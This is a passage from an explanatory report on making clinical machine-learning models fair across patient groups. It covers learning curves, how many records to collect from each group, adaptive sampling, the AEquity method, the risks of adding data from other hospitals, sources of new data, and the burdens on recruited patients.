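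When the curve is flat, the developer can try a more flexible model on the same patients. Noise is the same for every model, so a clear improvement means the old model was too simple. Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in census data on income in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*. Changing the shares of men and women in the training set had little effect on either group's results except at the extremes. Allowing deeper decision trees narrowed the gap in true positive rates and tended to improve overall accuracy.

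Learning curves from real data often show that a gap between groups has more than one cause. In the same kind of census data, Chen and colleagues narrowed the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40% by increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people. Extrapolating the curves to unlimited data still left a gap of about 4 percentage points.

They also predicted deaths in hospital from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive care patients in Boston. Errors fell in all five ethnic groups as the training set grew, and some of the gaps between groups narrowed. But Hispanic patients had the lowest error despite making up only 3.4% of the sample, compared with 71% for White patients, so the size of a group was a poor guide to how accurate the model was for it.

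The researchers then looked for types of patient with unusually large gaps in error rates between ethnic groups. Among cancer patients, the rates ranged from 12% to 30%. When a gap is concentrated in one disease, recording a relevant detail, such as the stage of each tumour, could help more than adding thousands of general records.

The floor is the hardest part of the curve to estimate because it lies beyond the data. If B's error with 250 records had been 33% instead of 35%, the estimated floor would have fallen from 15% to about 12%. A developer who tests on a few dozen sick patients could easily see a two-point difference by chance, so it is wise to repeat the subsampling many times and report a range. Borza and colleagues add that finding the true cause of a gap requires comparing against the best possible model, which is often impractical to compute.

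A group's share of the data sometimes has no effect on how well a model performs for that group. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) proposes predicting when this share matters from how separable the subgroups are in the model's internal representation of its inputs. The paper warns that estimates of separability are unreliable in small samples, and that organisations could misuse the finding to avoid paying for data on marginalised groups.

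### The best share for each group

If records are the problem, the next decision is how to divide them between the groups. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, extend the learning curve so that a group can benefit from other groups' records as well as its own:

risk_g = σ_g² ÷ n_g^p + τ_g² ÷ n^q + δ_g

Risk is the model's average error in group g, n_g is the number of records from that group, and n is the number in the whole dataset. σ_g² measures how much the group depends on its own records, τ_g² measures how much it benefits from records from any group, and δ_g is the error that remains however much data is collected. The exponents p and q determine how quickly error falls as n_g and n grow. For example, if blood pressure raises the risk of stroke equally in groups A and B but the groups have different baseline risks, records from both groups help the model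 learn the effect of blood pressure, while only B's records help it learn B's baseline.

The average risk in the region is the sum of the groups' risks, each multiplied by the group's share of the population, γ_g. For a fixed total number of records, the last two terms are the same however the developer divides them. The best division therefore minimises the sum of γ_g × σ_g² ÷ n_g^p. At that point, one more record must be worth the same in every group, or the developer could do better by swapping a record from one group for a record from another. The value of one more record is

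p × γ_g × σ_g² ÷ n_g^(p+1)

Setting this equal across groups gives the rule

best share of group g ∝ (γ_g × σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

In the running example, B makes up 30% of the region. If p = 1 and σ² is the same in both groups, the best shares for B and A are in the ratio √0.3 to √0.7, or 0.548 to 0.837. B should therefore supply about 40% of the records, more than its share of the population, because returns diminish as a group's records accumulate. B has fewer records than A in a proportional dataset, so an additional record from B improves the model more. If B's σ² were four times A's, the best share for B would be 57%.

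A developer who already has 9,000 records from A and 1,000 from B can only add to them. The table shows how 2,000 new records change the group-specific part of the risk, σ_g² ÷ n_g, again with p = 1 and equal σ².

| Division of the new records | From B | Fall in A | Fall in B | Fall across the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to B | 2,000 | 0% | 67% | 53% |
| Equal | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 42% |
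| In proportion to the region | 600 | 13% | 38% | 33% |
| In proportion to the old dataset | 200 | 17% | 17% | 17% |

Collecting all the new records from B is best because B is so far below its ideal share. One more record from B reduces the region's risk about 35 times as much as one more from A, so B's records are better value even if they cost ten times as much. Under these assumptions, roughly the first 4,900 new records should all come from B.

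These percentages apply only to the error that comes from having too few of a group's own records. In the learning curve above, that shortage caused 5 of B's 20 percentage points of error. Cutting those 5 points by two thirds would lower B's error to 16.7% and the region's average error from 13% to 12%.

### Testing the formula on skin lesions

Rolf and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise malignant skin lesions on sets of 4,092 photographs, varying the share that came from patients aged 55 or over. Overall performance, measured by AUROC, dropped sharply when that share fell below 20%. It hardly changed over a wide middle range, although the results for each age group could still vary considerably. A developer may therefore be able to choose a mix that helps the weaker group with little loss in overall performance.

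The estimated exponents were 0.20 for older patients and 0.13 for younger ones, far below the convenient p = 1. Doubling a group's images therefore reduced the group-specific part of its error by only 13% for older patients and 9% for younger ones. Extra images of older patients also helped younger patients, but extra images of younger patients did little for older ones.

If p were 0.2 in the running example, the best share for B would be 33% instead of 40%. Giving 2,000 new records to B would still cut the region's group-specific risk the most, but only by 8%, compared with 6% for an equal split and 5% for a proportional one. The ranking of the options is therefore less sensitive to p than the size of the predicted benefit is. The formula for the best share is only a rough guide here, because it assumes that every group has the same exponent and that the overall risk is an average of the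 groups' risks, which does not hold for AUROC.

A team could estimate the curves from a small pilot and use them to plan the main collection. Rolf and colleagues tried this with book reviews, the largest of their five datasets. They drew 2,500 reviews from each of two genres, estimated the curves, and calculated the mix that would minimise the error in the worse-predicted genre. On average, models trained on that mix had lower error in the worse-predicted genre than models trained on equal or proportional mixes, with no loss of overall accuracy.

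But the recommended mix varied widely between ten repetitions of the pilot. The recommended share of history books ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new dataset of 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% for one of 40,000. The recommendation becomes less reliable as a team extrapolates further beyond its pilot. Most clinical pilots would have far fewer than 2,500 patients in a minority group, so it seems safer to use a pilot to choose the next few hundred records than to fix the design of a whole study.

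### Collecting in rounds

With adaptive sampling, a developer spends the data collection budget in stages instead of committing it all at the start. The developer collects a small batch, trains the model, finds the group with the most to gain, collects the next batch from that group, and repeats until the money runs out. The methods differ mainly in how they define "the most to gain".

Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, choose the group with the highest error. Their algorithm works as follows:

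1. Draw two records from each group. Put one in the training set and keep the other for testing.
2. Train one model on all the training records.
3. For each group, measure the error on its test records and add a margin for uncertainty. The margin shrinks as the group's records accumulate.
4. Choose the group with the highest total, unless some group has fallen below a minimum number of records, in which case choose that group.
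5. Draw another pair of records from the chosen group, then return to step 2.

The margin and the minimum keep a chance early result from determining all later sampling. If B's first few test patients happen to be easy cases, B looks well served, and an algorithm that relied on measured error alone might never sample it again. In simulations, such an algorithm often settled on the wrong mix of groups, while the versions that kept exploring approached the right mix.

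Worst-group sampling can also waste records on a group whose accuracy cannot improve. On census data, the type of model tested could predict white men's incomes with only about 80.5% accuracy, even when trained on white men alone, yet the algorithm would keep sampling them. A modified version also tracks whether each group's accuracy has been rising. On artificial data, it left the worst group's accuracy about the same and raised the other group's by four points, because it collected more records from the group that could still improve.

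Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, build this idea into the goal from the start. A developer has a fixed budget, a cost per record for each group, and a weight a_g for how much the model's performance in each group matters. At every step, the algorithm spends the next sum of money on the group where it expects the largest gain in

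a_A × performance in A + a_B × performance in B

The greedy rule estimates the gain from how much performance rose over the last few batches. The paper proves that the rule finds the best allocation if returns diminish steadily and the benefit of a group's next record does not depend on how many records the other groups have. The second condition holds when each group has its own model. In numerical experiments, the rule also came close to the best allocation when the groups did affect one another.

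The two goals lead to different choices if B's error is 20% and cannot fall further, while A's could still fall from 10% to 8%. Worst-group sampling would keep collecting records from B, whereas the budget method would collect them from A, even though that widens the gap in error between the groups.

Cai and colleagues tested their method on polygenic risk scores, which estimate a person's risk of disease from many genetic variants. About 78% of participants in the studies behind such scores have European ancestry and 2% have African ancestry, and many scores work less well in people of African descent. The team simulated genomes for both populations and a disease that affected 5% of each. The developer started with 500 training pairs per population, each with one person who had the disease and one who didn't, and had a total budget of 5,000 pairs. Cai and colleagues measured performance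 as the average benefit per person from a preventive treatment, minus its cost.

| Training pairs | Benefit per person, African ancestry | Benefit per person, European ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.69 | 0.16 |
| 5,000 | 2.31 | 0.45 |

Worst-group sampling collected data only from people of European ancestry, because their score was worse at every stage. This produced a very small benefit for them in place of a large one for people of African ancestry. Sampling in proportion to the American population also favoured people of European ancestry. When the budget method weighted the populations by size, it achieved a higher total benefit than proportional sampling and a better score for people of African ancestry.

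The researchers deliberately made this disease easier to predict in people of African ancestry, the opposite of the usual pattern. The simulation therefore shows how the goals can conflict, but not whom real genetic studies should recruit.

### Choosing between proportional, equal and worst-group goals

Someone has to choose a goal before calculating which dataset best meets it. The table shows four goals applied to a new dataset for the region, assuming that p = 1 and that both groups have the same floor.

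| Goal | B's share if σ² is equal | B's share if σ² is four times as large in B | Value behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional sampling | 30% | 30% | Each group has the same presence in the data as in the population |
| Equal sampling | 50% | 50% | Each group has the same presence, whatever its size |
| Lowest average risk | 40% | 57% | An error counts the same whichever patient suffers it |
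| Lowest risk in the worst-off group | 50% | 80% | The patients whom the model serves worst come first |

Proportional sampling suits a dataset that many teams will use for unforeseen purposes. Borza and colleagues add that a representative dataset can give research legitimacy, and that an unrepresentative one may undermine trust in it. But proportional sampling does not ensure equal accuracy across groups. In *Fairness Issues and Mitigations in (Differentially Private) Socio-Demographic Data Processes*, Ko, Ziani and colleagues (2024) simulated a proportional 1% survey of incomes in Nebraska. The statewide estimate was well within the target error, but the estimates for Native American, Black and Asian residents had consistently larger errors than the estimate for White residents.

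They propose setting a maximum error for each group and finding the cheapest sample that respects every limit. In their formula, the number of people needed from a group depends on how much its members vary and how much error is tolerable:

n_g ≥ C_g ÷ (α × e_g²)

Here C_g is the variance within the group, e_g is the largest acceptable error and α is the accepted chance of exceeding it. Under this formula, estimating a disease rate near 20% to within 5 percentage points, with a 10% chance of a larger error, requires 640 patients from B. The bound is conservative, and the usual normal approximation gives about 175. Neither number depends on B's share of the population.

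Equal sampling is simple and gives similar precision in each group when the groups are about equally variable. It is a poor choice when there are many groups, some of them tiny, or when one group is much harder to predict than another. In a simplified model with one feature, Borza and colleagues show that equal accuracy requires the number of records from each group to be proportional to the variance of its label noise. If the standard deviation of that noise is twice as large in group B as in group A, B needs four times as many records.

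Changing the mix of patient groups in the training data may not make a model equally accurate for each group. Borza and colleagues trained models on samples of 2,000 records, drawn from 48,612 intensive care records, to predict recovery. When they drew patients directly from the pooled data, they could equalise AUROC between age groups by changing the mix. For ethnicity and gender, AUROC was higher for one group at every mix they tried. Across their datasets, more representative training data rarely produced fairer models.

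The worst-group goal gives priority to the patients who fare worst, which many people find attractive in medicine, but it gives no weight to improvements for other groups, however large. A goal that rewards equality for its own sake can be worse, because it can lead to levelling down, which means making groups more equal by making some worse off and none better off. Cai and colleagues show that a large enough penalty for inequality would favour performance scores of 1, 1 and 1 in three groups over scores of 2, 3 and 4.

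For a single clinical model with a known purpose, the weighted goal seems the most useful starting point. It makes the priorities visible, so clinicians and patients can dispute them, and it can give extra weight to a group that medicine has neglected. Adding a minimum standard for each group can prevent a good average from hiding a dangerous result. How to weigh a missed cancer in group B against a false alarm in group A still depends on the disease and its treatment.

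### AEquity and the choice between records and labels

The methods so far assume that the team has the right label and needs to choose whom to sample. AEquity also tests the label. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, designed it to guide both decisions from a small part of the data. It computes a value called AEq for each combination of a group, a label and a type of model:

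1. Take a small sample with equal numbers of patients from each group.
2. Pass each record through the early layers of the planned model, which turn it into a list of numbers. Keep these layers fixed.
3. Select patients with one label from one group, such as Black patients with pneumonia. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on increasing numbers of these patients.
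4. Plot the reconstruction error against the number of patients, fit a curve, and use its second derivative, which measures how the slope changes, to estimate how many patients the network needs.

AEq is the base-2 logarithm of that estimate, so an increase of 1 means twice as many patients. A high value suggests that the group's records are varied and harder to learn from. The values are comparable only between groups with the same label and the same type of model.

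The team also calculates AEq for the groups combined and follows this rule:

| Pattern | Interpretation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The groups' values differ for one label and are closer for another | The first label may mean different things in the two groups | Use the label with the smallest difference |
| The combined value is lower than each group's own value | The groups are similar, and one has too few records | Collect balanced data from both |
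| The combined value is higher than a group's own value | One group is more varied than the other | Give priority to the group with the higher value |

The logic behind the last two rows is that pooling similar patients makes learning easier, whereas pooling dissimilar ones gives the network more variation to learn.

#### Chest X-rays

Gulamali and colleagues calculated AEq for nine findings from 1,024 chest X-rays, half from Black and half from White patients. They then used the rule to assemble training sets of 30,000 images. With a standard image network, the gap in AUROC between Black and White patients shrank by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the finding.

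For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the model improved for both groups, with AUROC rising from 0.64 to 0.69 in Black patients and from 0.69 to 0.70 in White patients. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces, the gap between the groups narrowed by 29%, but the model became worse for both, with AUROC falling from 0.65 to 0.61 in Black patients and from 0.67 to 0.63 in White patients.

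Results with a vision transformer, a larger and more accurate network, were mixed. For four of the nine findings, AEquity kept the original group proportions, so nothing changed. Among the other five, AUROC in Black patients rose for three and fell for two. Simple balanced collection gave Black patients a higher AUROC than AEquity in three of those five. Many of the differences were small, with overlapping confidence intervals.

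The researchers also compared Black patients on Medicaid, the American insurance programme for people with low incomes, with White patients. The gap in false negative rates shrank by 33.3%, and the gap in precision (positive predictive value) by 94.6%. They report that the gap in true positive rates shrank by only 14.4%. This is puzzling because true positive and false negative rates always add up to 100%, so the two gaps should be the same size.

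#### Insurance claims

The team compared three possible labels using 1,024 patients from the data behind the health-cost algorithm. Among high-risk patients, AEq differed by 0.47 between Black and White patients when the label was total cost, which corresponds to needing about 39% more patients in one group than in the other. The difference was not statistically significant when the label was the number of active chronic conditions. AEquity therefore identified the better label from 3% of the data, although that label was already known to be better. Among low-risk patients, the difference was significant for all three labels.

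#### A national health survey

The last test was to predict death from any cause, using 47,261 records from NHANES, an American survey that combines interviews with physical examinations. The difference in AEq between Black and White participants was 1.00 for death within one year and 0.60 for death within five years. Switching to the five-year label and giving priority to records from Black participants reduced the gap in AUROC by up to 80%.

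Part of this result comes from changing what is predicted, and a five-year prediction may be no use to a doctor who needs to know about the coming year. The published AEq values also fit the rule poorly. They were 7.0 for both the combined data and White participants, and 6.6 for Black participants, so the rule as written would have given priority to White participants. The experiment supports the team's chosen mix of data more than it supports using AEquity to choose it.

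### From simulated collection to real patients

In all of these experiments, "collecting" a record meant taking it from an existing database or generating it on a computer. The AEquity experiments, for instance, used only retrospective data. None of the papers on optimal allocation, adaptive sampling or AEquity reports that a hospital used the method to recruit patients or gather new clinical data, so the methods' value in a live clinical setting is unproven.

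Collecting new data involves difficulties that don't show up when working from an existing database. Patients may decline to take part, five-year survival takes five years to observe, and later batches may come from new equipment. Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted collection can burden a group with surveillance or bypass its consent, and Gulamali and colleagues point to a long history of mistrust. The cost of a record from B should include the interpreters, transport and follow-up that make taking part possible. If the budget omits them, the records will come only from the patients in B who are easiest to reach.

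Developers can also rarely choose individual patients. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) describes the practical decision as which outside datasets to add in full to improve accuracy for a chosen group. A hospital that supplies more patients from group B also has its own scanners, labels and mix of diseases. In Borza and colleagues' intensive care data, choosing hospitals to raise a group's share sometimes made the model worse for every group.

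## Choosing new data sources that do not make the model worse

Suppose the developer in the running example finds a second hospital that can supply 2,000 records, all from patients in group B. Buying them would triple the number of records from B but could make the model worse for the patients the developer wants to help.

### How a model learns the hospital instead of the disease

Suppose the disease causes a shadow on chest X-rays. At both hospitals, the shadow appears in 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. The hospitals differ only in how common the disease is, with 10% of patients affected at the original hospital and 1% at the second.

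| | Original hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 1,000 | 20 |
| Sick patients with the shadow | 800 | 16 |
| Healthy patients | 9,000 | 1,980 |
| Healthy patients with the shadow | 900 | 198 |
| Share of patients with the shadow who are sick | 47% | 7% |

A model trained only at the original hospital gives every patient with the shadow a 47% risk. With an alarm threshold of 20%, it flags 16 of the 20 sick patients at the second hospital. The developer then retrains the model on records from both hospitals. If the model can identify the hospital from the image, it gives patients with the shadow at the second hospital a 7% risk and flags none of them. Sensitivity there falls from 80% to zero, and everyone affected is in group B. Average accuracy at the second hospital still rises from 90% to 99%, because the 198 false alarms disappear.

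Researchers call this kind of link between hospital and disease a spurious correlation, because the scanner does not cause the illness. Whether it does harm depends on why the rates differ. If the disease really is that rare at the second hospital, 7% is the correct risk there. But if its doctors test too few patients, or if the model later runs at a clinic with the same scanner and sicker patients, 7% is too low and the model will miss people who need treatment.

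### When a second hospital made chest X-ray models worse

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, measured how often adding data from another hospital makes a model worse. They used four public collections of chest X-rays, each with at least 100,000 images, and treated each collection as one hospital. Disease rates varied widely between collections. For example, fluid in the lungs appeared in 26% of the images in one and 1.2% in another.

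For every ordered pair of hospitals and each of nine labels, such as pneumonia, the team trained one network on the first hospital's images and another on images from both. They tested both networks on new images from the two hospitals, calculated accuracy separately for sick and healthy patients at each hospital, and compared each network's lowest of the four figures. These groups are not demographic, so the experiment shows that accuracy fell for some patients at some hospital, but not that it fell for an ethnic group or one sex.

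Adding the second hospital lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 cases, or 43%. This is surprising because the added images came from one of the two hospitals in the test. When the team kept the total number of training images the same, the share rose to 51%, so part of the benefit of a second hospital comes from having more images.

The pattern of errors suggests that the networks were using the hospital as a clue. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients who could be classified correctly from their hospital alone and fell for the others. Networks trained only to recognise disease also encoded enough information to identify the hospital almost perfectly, even for hospitals absent from their training data. Cropping out the edges of an image would not solve this, because a network could identify which of four hospitals an image came from 73% of the time using only a patch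 of 8 by 8 pixels at the centre.

Adding data from a second hospital almost always improved recognition of an enlarged heart but seldom improved recognition of pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that pneumonia is harder to see, so the model has more to gain from using the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis. For most diseases, the added data also did more harm when the disease was rarer at the added hospital than at the original one. A hospital might undo part of this harm by setting its own alarm threshold.

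### Balancing the disease rates

To fix this, the team discarded healthy patients from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the two hospitals' rates matched. A patient's hospital then no longer predicts the disease in the training data as a whole. In the example above, the developer would keep all 20 sick patients from the second hospital but only 180 of the 1,980 healthy ones, discarding 90% of the data it bought.

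Adding the second hospital's data had made the model worse in 47 cases. Balancing the mixture gave better results than leaving it unbalanced in 45 of these, but it beat training on one hospital in only 33. In the other 14, the developer would have done better to leave the second hospital out. Adding the second hospital's data had helped in 61 cases, and balancing made the result worse in 26 of them, probably because it discards data.

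Balancing tended to help most when disease rates differed widely between hospitals. It can fail because, even when the overall rates are equal, the hospital may still help predict disease among patients whose images look alike. A developer should therefore compare three models, one trained on the original data, one on the full mixture and one on the balanced mixture.

### The trade-off between more data and more shift

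Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, describe the general problem. More records reduce the error that comes from learning on a limited sample, but records from a different population move the training distribution away from the deployment distribution. For the total variation distance, the size of this move is easy to calculate:

distance of the mixture = share of outside records × distance of the outside source

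If a hospital has 1,000 records and adds 3,000 from a source at a distance of 0.4 from its own data, the mixture is at a distance of 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 from that data. The training set is four times as large, but it is now closer to the outside source than to the hospital's own patients.

The researchers studied this trade-off in models that predict death in intensive care, using records from 12 American hospitals. Each hospital supplied 1,500 patients for training and 400 for testing. The effect of adding a source depended on the hospital where the model was tested. For example, adding one hospital's records to the training data raised AUROC by 0.08 at a second hospital but lowered it by 0.01 at a third.

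Demographic similarity was a poor guide to which sources would help. The share of Black patients ranged from 1% to 53% across the hospitals. But differences between hospitals in age, sex, race or death rates did not significantly predict how well a model trained at one would work at another, although the result for racial mix was of borderline significance.

A better guide was a classifier trained to distinguish the two hospitals' patients. For each record, it estimates the probability s(x) that the record came from the candidate hospital rather than the hospital that will use the model. The candidate's score is the average of s(x) over its own records. With equal numbers of records from each hospital, a score near 0.5 means the classifier cannot distinguish the two groups of patients, while a score near 1 means the groups are very different.

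Higher scores were associated with worse performance, but the correlation was only −0.30, so the score explained about 9% of the variation. The score also predicts how well a model trained only on the candidate's records would perform, which is only loosely related (a correlation of 0.47) to the effect of adding those records to local ones. The score can help decide which candidates to test first, but it is too weak a predictor to justify a purchase.

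At one hospital, a model trained on local records had an AUROC of 0.842. Adding the three sources with the lowest scores raised it to 0.855, adding the three with the highest scores lowered it to 0.826, and adding a mixture of all the sources left it unchanged.

The effects on fairness varied widely between hospitals. At one hospital, adding the three closest sources cut the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served subgroups from 33 percentage points to 5. At another, the same strategy widened the gap from 20 points to 45 and lowered accuracy in the worst-served subgroup from 75% to 50%. Shen and colleagues attribute the second result to small samples, which is an equally good reason to be cautious about the first. A source chosen to raise overall AUROC therefore needs a separate check for each subgroup.

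### Testing a source on a small sample

The two studies suggest a way to test a data source before paying for all of its data. Neither team tried the whole procedure, but most of the steps follow from their results.

1. Set aside test records from the intended patients, with as many sick patients from each subgroup as possible, and never train on them.
2. Ask each candidate hospital for its disease rate in each subgroup, its definition of the disease, its rules for testing and its equipment. Reject any whose labels mean something different.
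3. Obtain a few hundred records from each remaining candidate. Train a classifier to tell them from local records, and rank the candidates by their average score on records held back from its training. This step needs no disease labels, because Shen and colleagues found almost the same correlation with and without them.
4. Pay for labels on the sample from the most promising candidate. Check whether a classifier can recognise the hospital among sick patients alone and among healthy patients alone. If it can, and the disease rates differ widely, the model may well learn the hospital.
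5. Train the model on local records, on local records plus the sample, and on a balanced version of the two. Keep the proportions of the planned purchase. To imitate adding 2,000 records to 10,000, for example, add 200 to 1,000. Repeat with several random selections.
6. Compare sensitivity and false positive rates for each subgroup at each hospital. Reject the source if any subgroup loses more than a limit set in advance.
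7. If the source passes, buy it in batches and repeat steps 5 and 6 after each one.

Extra records usually help a small training set more than a large one, so a source that makes the model worse in the small test will probably do so at full size too. An improvement in the small test is weaker evidence that the source will help at full size. With 100 sick patients from B in the test set, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the test can detect serious harm but cannot confirm a small gain.

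### Five ways to obtain the missing patients

Adding a new hospital is only one way to fill a gap in the data. The best choice depends on whether the developer needs a large training set, a small set to adjust an existing model, or reliable test data.

| Source of data | Main advantage | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted recruitment at existing sites | Same equipment and labelling rules | Slow, and limited to patients who can reach those sites |
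| New sites | Many patients at once | Years of agreements and data standardisation, and a risk of site shortcuts |
| A small diverse set for fine-tuning | Few records needed | Expert time for each record |
| A national cohort | Large, and often free to researchers | Volunteers only, and dependent on public funding |
| Synthetic images | No new patients to recruit | Only as good as the real images behind them |

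Targeted recruitment avoids the problem in the two-hospital example because patients from A and B are scanned on the same machines. Without it, even careful studies can miss most of the groups they need. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, cite a study that tested a melanoma model on 435 new patients, 96% of whom were White. The model detected 97% of the melanomas, but the study provides little evidence of how well it works for patients who are not White.

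### Fine-tuning on a small diverse set

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a small amount of new data. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) tried this with 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford's clinics. The collection, Diverse Dermatology Images, contains 208 images of light skin, 241 of intermediate skin and 207 of dark skin. Biopsies had confirmed every diagnosis. Where possible, the team matched each lesion on dark skin with one on light skin that had the same diagnosis, from a patient of the same sex and similar age.

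Three existing cancer models, which had scored AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.94 on their original test data, scored 0.56 to 0.67 on the new images. All three did worse on dark skin. One of them, DeepDerm, detected 69% of cancers on light skin and 23% on dark skin. The team could fine-tune two of the models, and the gap closed in both:

| Model | AUROC before, light skin | AUROC before, dark skin | AUROC after, light skin | AUROC after, dark skin |
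|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM10000 model | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

In an earlier paper, *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), the team retrained DeepDerm without adding diverse images, using three methods designed to make models reliable across groups. None of the methods significantly narrowed the gap.

The collection is small, but for each image two dermatologists agreed on the patient's skin type, specialists reviewed the biopsy result, and four dermatologists checked that nothing in the picture could identify the patient. Labelling the photographs by eye would have taken less work but been less fair. Three dermatologists who judged them this way recognised 72% of the cancers on light skin and 59% of those on dark skin, so a model trained on their judgments would have learned a label bias.

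All the images came from one institution, so the experiment cannot show that the improvement would carry over to another hospital. Doctors also biopsy only suspicious lesions, so the collection leaves out most harmless ones. *DDI-CoCo* (2024) reproduced the finding and found a similar gap between lesions that contrast strongly with the surrounding skin and lesions that do not. Fine-tuning also narrowed that gap. In October 2026, Pham and colleagues still cited the collection as evidence for deliberate dataset design, but added that demographic balance alone does not remove bias.

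One reason is that patients in different places have different skin diseases. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of these differences from that of skin tone. They kept a network trained on skin cancers fixed and fitted a simple classifier to its outputs for each new task. Balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy over the disease categories, was 0.62 on familiar cancers and 0.21 on a collection dominated by other conditions, such as rashes and infections. On the Stanford images, the gap in balanced accuracy between skin tones was 0.14. Across the four networks in the study, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.18 and did not consistently favor one skin tone.

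This does not refute the earlier result. Kunwor and colleagues fitted their classifier to some of the Stanford images before measuring the gap, which is a light form of the fine-tuning that had closed it. The two figures also come from different tasks, one telling cancers from harmless lesions and the other involving seven disease categories. But the experiment is a good reason to check the mix of diseases before paying for images of a wider range of skin tones.

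The study also suggests that a suitable starting model can be adapted with little data and at low cost. With ten labelled examples per category, a network trained on a wide range of skin images reached a balanced accuracy of 0.41, slightly better than with the full training set, while the cancer network reached only 0.19. All the computing ran on a free cloud service. However, an accuracy of 0.41 is far too low for diagnosis, and both image collections were American, used in place of images from the poorer clinics the researchers had in mind.

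### National cohorts

A national cohort recruits volunteers from across a country and shares their data with many research teams. The largest that links genomes to medical records is All of Us, run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The June 30, 2026 release of All of Us covers more than 747,000 participants, with 535,000 genomes and nearly 482,000 electronic health records (NIH, 2026). Registered researchers can use the data for free.

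NIH reports that 86% of the participants come from groups that medical research has historically under-represented. The definition is broad and includes women, older adults and rural residents, so the figure is weak evidence of how well any one ethnic group is represented. A developer still has to count the patients with the relevant disease in each subgroup. The participants' records also come from many health systems, so a model can again learn shortcuts based on a record's source.

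The programme has enrolled more than 883,000 people and aims for a million, but its future growth is uncertain. Stanciuc (2026), in *NIH unveils world's largest genomics-health database*, reports that the database's release coincided with a 72% cut to the programme's budget. A developer who needs five more years of follow-up data cannot count on getting it.

### Synthetic images

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, generated images of under-represented patients with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures. They trained it on real images, along with the diagnosis where known and, in some versions, an attribute such as the patient's sex. They then generated equal numbers of images for each value of the attribute while keeping the original disease rates, and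 trained a diagnostic model on the real and synthetic images together.

When chest X-ray models were trained on one collection and tested on another, synthetic images raised the average AUROC by 5.2% and shrank the gap between the sexes by 44.6%. The skin disease experiment created a severe shortage by limiting one sex to 100 training images. On photographs from Australia, synthetic images improved sensitivity for dangerous conditions by 63.5% and reduced the gap between the sexes to less than a seventh of its size.

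The size of the benefit from synthetic images depends on the comparison. On tissue slides from a new hospital, the best model was trained with both synthetic images and random colour changes. It was 48.5% more accurate than a model trained with neither, but only 3.2% more accurate than one trained with the colour changes alone, which require almost no extra resources. In the skin experiment, the image generator was also trained on real Australian photographs without diagnoses, so some of the gain may come from those photographs.

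A generator cannot add information that is missing from its training images. If it was trained on only a few images of melanomas on dark skin, it may copy them, produce inaccurate ones or reveal details of real patients. In the 2023 preprint of the study, dermatologists judged only about half of 488 synthetic skin images good enough to diagnose from. Ktena and colleagues recommend clearly marking synthetic images in any shared dataset and using them only while continuing to collect real data. Zhang and colleagues also consider synthetic data less effective than real, representative data.

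Newer generators can produce rarer combinations of attributes. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) describes a set of about 415,000 synthetic chest X-rays, with roughly equal numbers for each combination of age, sex and race, and reports better results for underserved subgroups. However, *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) finds that synthetic images of minority patients can show which subgroups a model serves worst, but not how well the model performs for them. The test set therefore still has to consist of real patients.

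### Burdens on the people recruited

Targeted recruitment places the greatest burden on people whom medicine has often served badly. Surveillance, missing consent and mistrust can be problems, and how serious they are depends on the data source.

Reusing old records takes no time from patients, but researchers may do it without asking their permission. For the Diverse Dermatology Images collection, researchers searched Stanford's records for patients who had had a biopsy and described themselves as Black, Hispanic or Latino. Stanford's ethics board approved the study, and the team removed identifying details. Ktena and colleagues used data whose original collectors had obtained informed consent. Even so, a patient who agreed to one study may not have expected a company to train a product on the images years later.

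Small groups also face a greater privacy risk. If a dataset contains only three older women from group B with a rare cancer, a neighbour or an insurer might recognise one of them without seeing a name. Collecting more details about the group makes recognition easier, and synthetic images can carry the same risk if the generator memorises rare cases.

Pham and colleagues warn that an accurate tool can widen disparities if it is available only where dermatologists are already concentrated. In that case, patients in B could supply the data for a model that mainly helps patients in A.

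Leaving people out of a dataset does not protect them if hospitals use the model on them anyway. DeepDerm missed 77% of the cancers on dark skin, and Daneshjou and colleagues note that patients with darker skin already receive skin cancer diagnoses later, with more illness and more deaths. This is a strong argument for collecting the data, but it does not justify collecting them without consent or giving nothing in return.

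Several practices can address both concerns. A pilot can show that 500 records are enough, so other patients need not contribute theirs. Consent forms can state whether companies will use the data, and warn that withdrawing a record may not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Talking to patients before recruitment starts, as the English oximeter team did in focus groups, gives them a chance to change the plan.

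Participants can also receive something directly, as in All of Us, which has returned more than 733,000 health-related DNA results to over 277,000 people. For a clinical model, the closest equivalent is access to the finished tool. The developer's contract with the second hospital could guarantee this access for the hospital's patients and require regular reports on how well the model works for them.

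## Correcting for shift with the data already in hand

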